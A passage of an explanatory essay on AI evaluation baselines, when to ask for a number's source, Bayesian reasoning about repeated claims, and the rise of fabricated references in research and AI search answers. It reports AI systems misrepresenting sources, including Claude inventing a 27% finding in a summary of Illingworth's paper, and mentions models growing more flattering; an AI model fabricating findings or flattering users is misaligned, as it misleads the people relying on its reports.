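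Human baselines have the same difficulty. People who still agree to work without AI may differ from the rest of their profession, and those who normally use it may do unusually badly without it. If researchers let participants use AI, as may happen with the planned new forecasting baseline, the result partly measures AI. Researchers can't avoid this entirely, but they can report which tools participants used and which they normally use at work. An unaided baseline still measures what people can do alone, and a baseline with AI shows what an employer would lose by replacing them.

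### Whether to hold the contest at all

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues object to making AI compete with people at all in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026). They argue that benchmarks steer research, so a field that counts a problem as solved when a machine beats a person will build machines that replace people. They argue that it will also neglect skills that matter only in collaboration, such as asking a useful question or admitting uncertainty. They cite research in which improving an AI's accuracy when working alone made the human-AI team less effective, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong.

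Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that tests with teams are slower and more expensive. They suggest using standalone benchmarks for quick screening, language models that imitate human users for intermediate tests, and real participants for systems that are close to release. But they warn that these models probably underrepresent people's biases, tiredness and diversity, and should not replace real participants in the final test. The same warning applies to estimates of what the world's population can do.

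This is a good argument against treating a win over people as the goal of research, but researchers still need baselines. Kulveit and colleagues want to know whether a human and an AI can achieve together what neither could alone, and nobody can answer that without measuring each one alone, as the LungDiag researchers did.

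## When it is fair to ask for a source

Reporting standards apply to papers, but people mostly argue about AI in posts and comments, where anyone can write that a model beats 90% of doctors without giving a source. A reader who doubts the number can ask where it came from. Whether the writer has to answer depends on the burden of proof, which is the obligation to support a statement that others have reason to doubt.

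### Who has the burden, and when it shifts

Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, start from an example by the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B is against it. M will invest only if convinced the property is profitable. If nobody says anything, M keeps the money and B gets his way, so the risk of failing to persuade falls on A. In an online argument, A is the person who posts the number, B is the person who doubts it, and M is everyone else reading.

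Walton and Macagno distinguish two burdens. The overall burden is fixed at the start and covers who has to prove what and how strong the proof must be. The local burden belongs to whoever has to answer the latest argument, so it can shift back and forth. In their continuation of the example, A cites a town planner who expects property values to rise, and B replies that the planner is A's brother-in-law. A then has to respond, and points out that many other experts agree. Similarly, when a person who has posted a number links to a study, the doubter has to explain what is wrong with the study, for example that it tested an old model, and can't just ask for a source again.

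Someone who makes a numerical claim has to support it, whether the listener doubts it or claims the opposite. A listener who only expresses doubt, for example by asking "Where does that 90% come from?", has nothing to prove, but one who replies "That's wrong, doctors are still far better" is making a comparative claim and needs evidence for it too.

When people ask for a source and get no reply, they easily conclude that the number is false. That is an argument from ignorance, which treats a lack of proof as disproof. The writer may have forgotten where they read the number, or thought everyone knew it, and neither affects how the model did against doctors. A writer can make the same mistake when defending a number, by arguing "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong", which Walton and Macagno quote from a critic of public debate.

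The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford think that argumentation theorists have borrowed too much from the law here. A court needs a threshold, such as "beyond reasonable doubt", because it has to reach a verdict. In a discussion, people often just want to know how strongly to believe something, so they may not need a threshold. Walton and Macagno reply that nobody could tell which arguments are relevant without an issue to settle, and that context usually supplies such an issue even in a short exchange. Hahn and Oaksford's view seems to fit better when someone is merely curious about a number. People need a threshold when they have to act on the number, by publishing it or buying a product because of it.

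### Wikipedia's rule and the habits of forums

Wikipedia needs a threshold for including a sentence, because the sentence is either in an article or not. Its verifiability policy, as worded in 2024, makes the editor who adds or restores material responsible for showing that it is verifiable, by citing a reliable published source that directly supports it. Anyone may remove material that lacks such a source, even if the editor who wrote it is sure it's true.

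The policy also says that editors who remove a sentence should state that they doubt a source exists. If they think one probably does, the policy encourages them to add it themselves. They can also tag the sentence "citation needed" and give others time to respond. Once someone has supplied a source in good faith, the local burden shifts, as in the example of the town planner, and anyone who still wants the sentence removed has to name a specific problem, such as that the source doesn't support it. The policy also warns editors against challenging material from only one point of view.

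Most technical forums have no such rule. People write from memory, and readers decide whom to believe. This is quicker, and it lets people contribute things they know from their own work, which Wikipedia excludes until someone publishes them. But a wrong number can circulate until somebody looks it up, as one commenter did in the thread about GPT-3 and next-word prediction.

### What an unsourced number is worth

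Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a rough idea of how much to believe a number that comes without a source. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 30% chance of being true before seeing anyone repeat it. The chance that someone repeats it is 0.6 if it's true and 0.4 if it's false. After seeing it repeated, the reader should believe it with probability

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 0.39.

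The claim is now nine percentage points more probable, but it is still more likely to be false than true. The size of the gain depends on the ratio of 0.6 to 0.4, which is 1.5. If people repeated false claims as readily as true ones, the ratio would be 1 and the repetition would not change the probability. If the number were so striking that people would repeat it more readily if it were false, the ratio would be below 1, and seeing it repeated should lower the reader's belief in it.

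Repeating a claim makes it more credible only if the sources are independent. The reader's belief would rise to 76% if five people had each found the evidence separately, but would stay at 39% if all five had copied the same post. Several articles say that experts score 90% on Humanity's Last Exam, and one of them credits the figure to research that doesn't contain it. The articles may all be repeating a single mistake.

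A source that the reader can check changes the probabilities much more. Suppose a search would turn up a measurement that supports the claim half the time if the claim is true, and 5% of the time if it's false. Finding one raises the reader's belief in the claim from 39% to 87%, while finding none lowers it to 25%. An unsuccessful search is only mild evidence against the claim, because many true claims have no source that a reader could easily find.

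Finding nothing would count for much more if true claims of that kind nearly always left a record. If a search would find support for 95% of the true ones, finding nothing would lower the reader's belief to about 3%. Someone who can't find any report of a football result that a friend mentioned has good reason to think the friend is wrong. In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) argue more generally that arguments from ignorance can be weak or strong depending on their content, although textbooks list them as a fallacy. Bayindir and colleagues at Cardiff University, who report experimental evidence for this account, note that scientists in many fields routinely draw conclusions from negative results.

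When a cited source turns out not to contain the number, readers can be nearly certain that the attribution is wrong, but the number itself may still be right. They should trust it about as much as they would if no source had been cited, or a little less if the false attribution suggests that the writer is careless.

### When the request is unfair

Scott Alexander describes one kind of unfair demand in *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014). He imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle thief in the Old West who tells ranchers that nothing stays the same over time, so the cow he is taking isn't the one they owned. But Heraclitus expects the bank to return the money he deposits, so he applies his strict standard only to other people's property.

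Alexander's second example is closer to arguments about AI. An official called the Science Czar rejects a study that favours the minimum wage, saying its statistical threshold is too lenient. When the economists meet a stricter one, he wants a randomised trial, and when they run a trial, he worries about unpublished studies with other results. Each objection is reasonable, but he then accepts a statistically insignificant trend in six Ohio restaurants as proof that the minimum wage does harm.

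Someone does the same with AI if they dismiss Microsoft's diagnosis study because it tested only 21 doctors, but repeat that 95% of AI pilots fail, a figure based on interviews at 52 organisations. Pointing out the inconsistency doesn't answer the objection, because 21 doctors is a small sample no matter who objects to it. The inconsistency is a reason to apply the same objection to the 95% figure, and to be wary of how the critic chooses which numbers to examine.

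Some people ask for sources to wear the other person out. This is called sealioning, after a 2014 strip of the webcomic *Wondermark*. A sealion politely asks for evidence again and again, often on side issues or points the other person has already dealt with, and claims to want only a debate. The first request looks exactly like an honest one, so the way to tell them apart is by the reaction to an answer. An honest doubter reads the source and either accepts it or says what is wrong with it, while a sealion ignores it and asks for another. A writer who has no source can also abuse the term by applying it to the first person who asks for one.

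Some knowledge about AI capabilities has never been published. An engineer who has run a model on her company's support requests for a month may know quite well how often it fails, but have nothing she can link to. A strict citation rule can also favor the wrong claim. In the case of next-word prediction, the misleading human perplexity of 12 came from a published paper, while the researchers who correctly said that models predict better than humans cited only common knowledge. "How do you know?" is therefore a better question than "Source?". The engineer can answer it by saying which model she used, how many requests it handled and who decided what counted as a failure. Her answer isn't as good as a published test, but readers can judge it.

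Published evidence can also be out of date. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they supplied in experiments from 2023 to 2025. But a Russian news article, Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a Stanford study in which the newest models almost never did this. The same study found that nearly half of the weaknesses researchers had reported in language models disappeared, on average 16 months after the first paper about them. Someone who says from daily use that invented references have become rare is therefore probably right, even without a citation, while the older range is probably wrong as a claim about today's models.

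### Why the speaker should usually go first

These objections are reasons to ask carefully. The main reason for putting the burden on the speaker is still that checking a number usually takes far more work than stating it. Someone who has just read a number can paste the link in seconds. The doubter doesn't know where to look and, after finding nothing, can't be sure of having looked everywhere.

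The gap between the time it takes to make a claim and the time it takes to check it grows when a person makes many claims at once. In 1994 the anthropologist Eugenie Scott named this technique the Gish gallop, after a creationist debater who used it. If a post contains ten numbers that each took ten seconds to type and would take 20 minutes to check, the post takes less than two minutes to write and a full reply takes more than three hours. Without a rule that the speaker must support the claims first, the person who takes the least care has the advantage.

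Language models have made it even easier to produce a convincing number. In April 2026, Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written. According to the summary, the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. As Illingworth (2026) explains in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, the paper was a study of poems about environmental change from workshops with two community groups. It didn't measure memory, and 27% appears nowhere in it. He noticed the error only because he knew the paper, and he thinks a precise figure makes a sentence feel checked. He now asks for the original source every time, which he says takes about two minutes.

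### When the citation fails

A citation doesn't help if the work it refers to doesn't exist. In May 2026, *The Lancet* published an audit, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers that cited at least one nonexistent work rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The audit found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected.

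Zhao and colleagues arrived at a much larger number by a different method. They checked the titles of 111 million references, from preprint archives and published papers, against large databases and then Google Scholar. Some real references always fail to match because of typing errors or missing records, so they measured the failure rate before language models came into wide use and counted only the increase since then. By August 2025, the increase was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central (biomedical papers), 0.39% on arXiv (preprints in fields such as physics and computer science) and 1.91% on SSRN (mainly social science and law). If the trend continued to the end of the year, the archives they studied would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

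Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central had 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz's team found there in more than three years. Topaz's team counted individual references it judged to be fabricated, so it may have missed many. Zhao and colleagues don't identify individual fakes, and their method assumes that nothing else made references harder to match after 2022. They consider their number a lower bound, but it would be too high if authors had begun citing more works that the databases don't include. The true number is uncertain, though both audits found a steep rise.

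Checks before publication catch only some invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also checked the journal versions of 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references, and 85.3% of the references they considered invented were still there. A familiar name doesn't show that a reference is real. When invented references credited real researchers, those researchers had 68.8% more publications than the ones credited in comparable genuine references.

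Invented references also appear in AI research. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked every paper from three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers contained at least one invented reference, and half of those came from the most recent conference. A reference can also be partly real. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing education, gives an example in which the title and venue are real but all the authors are wrong. A reader could find that paper by searching for its title but not for the listed authors.

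Most references in the literature are still genuine. Even on SSRN, an estimated 1.91% are invented, or about one in 52. In answers from AI search tools, a more common fault is citing a real source that doesn't support the sentence. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in which one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the cited sources. If unsupported claims occur independently, an answer with six claims has about an even chance of containing at least one. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Huang and Wu, 2025) tested AI search engines and "deep research" tools, which write longer reports with sources, and found citation accuracy of 40% to 80%. Those systems are more than a year old, so the exact range may no longer hold, but Petrova's article is from November 2026. In some of these cases, the tool may have linked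 to the wrong page.

A number can also appear in the cited paper even though nobody measured it. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, examined submissions to ICLR 2027, a major AI conference, and papers on arXiv. Some contained notes telling the authors to replace the reported results with real measurements before submission. One manuscript described all the values in a table as "simulated placeholder results". Shah lists 30 papers with notes like this or with blanks where results should be. He cautions that the notes don't prove that anyone intended to mislead, or that AI was involved. But someone who copied a number from one of those tables could link to a real paper for a result that nobody had measured.

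Invented references "may be a thing of the past", according to a late-November headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026). Those already in print will stay there unless someone corrects them, and better models don't guarantee that a genuine source supports the claim. So when a number matters, it makes sense to ask for the sentence or table that contains it as well as the link. Wikipedia's policy similarly suggests quoting the relevant passage when editors disagree about whether a source supports the text.

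### Deciding whether to ask

When deciding whether to ask for the source of a number, a reader can consider how much depends on it, how surprising it is, who can check it most easily, and whether they would ask the same of someone arguing the opposite.

The value of checking depends on what someone will do with the answer. Suppose a clinic would gain $30,000 from a diagnosis program if the claim about its accuracy is true and lose $20,000 if it's false. At a 39% chance that the claim is true, buying the program would lose about $400 on average, so the clinic shouldn't buy it. With the search probabilities above, there is a 23% chance that a search turns up good evidence, in which case buying would gain about $23,300 on average. Searching first is therefore worth about $5,300, far more than the value of the time it takes. Friends who discuss the same number but won't act on it don't need to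 check.

Surprising claims need more evidence. The table applies the same probabilities to claims that seem unlikely, doubtful and nearly certain at first.

| Belief at the start | After seeing the claim repeated | After also finding a supporting measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 44% |
| 30% | 39% | 87% |
| 90% | 93% | 99% |

A source would hardly change how likely the claim in the last row is to be true, so demanding one is mostly a nuisance. An example is the claim that current models can name nearly all the world's capitals. The claim in the first row is more likely false than true even with a supporting measurement, which fits Wikipedia's rule that exceptional claims need several good sources. How surprising a claim is depends on what the reader knows. Someone who last followed AI in 2024 will find many accurate claims about current models surprising, and should look for recent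 results before demanding that others prove them.

The person who states a number can usually check it most easily, because they have already seen it somewhere. But if one search would settle it, the person who doubts the number may as well do the search and post the result. Companies can check claims about their own products more easily than anyone else, and the law requires them to have evidence before they advertise those claims. Only the person making a first-hand report can supply its details.

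Readers can check whether they are applying the same standard to both sides by imagining the opposite result. Someone who asks which doctors took part in a comparison that AI won should also ask when AI loses. A stricter standard for one side is fair if its claim is more surprising or has more serious consequences, but the reader should be able to say which reason applies.

When a reader decides to ask for a source, a specific question works best, such as "Who were the 90% it beat, and where did you see that?" The writer can answer it in one line and is less likely to mistake it for an attempt to wear them down. If the writer doesn't answer, the reader can say that the number has no known source and stop repeating it, without claiming that it's false.
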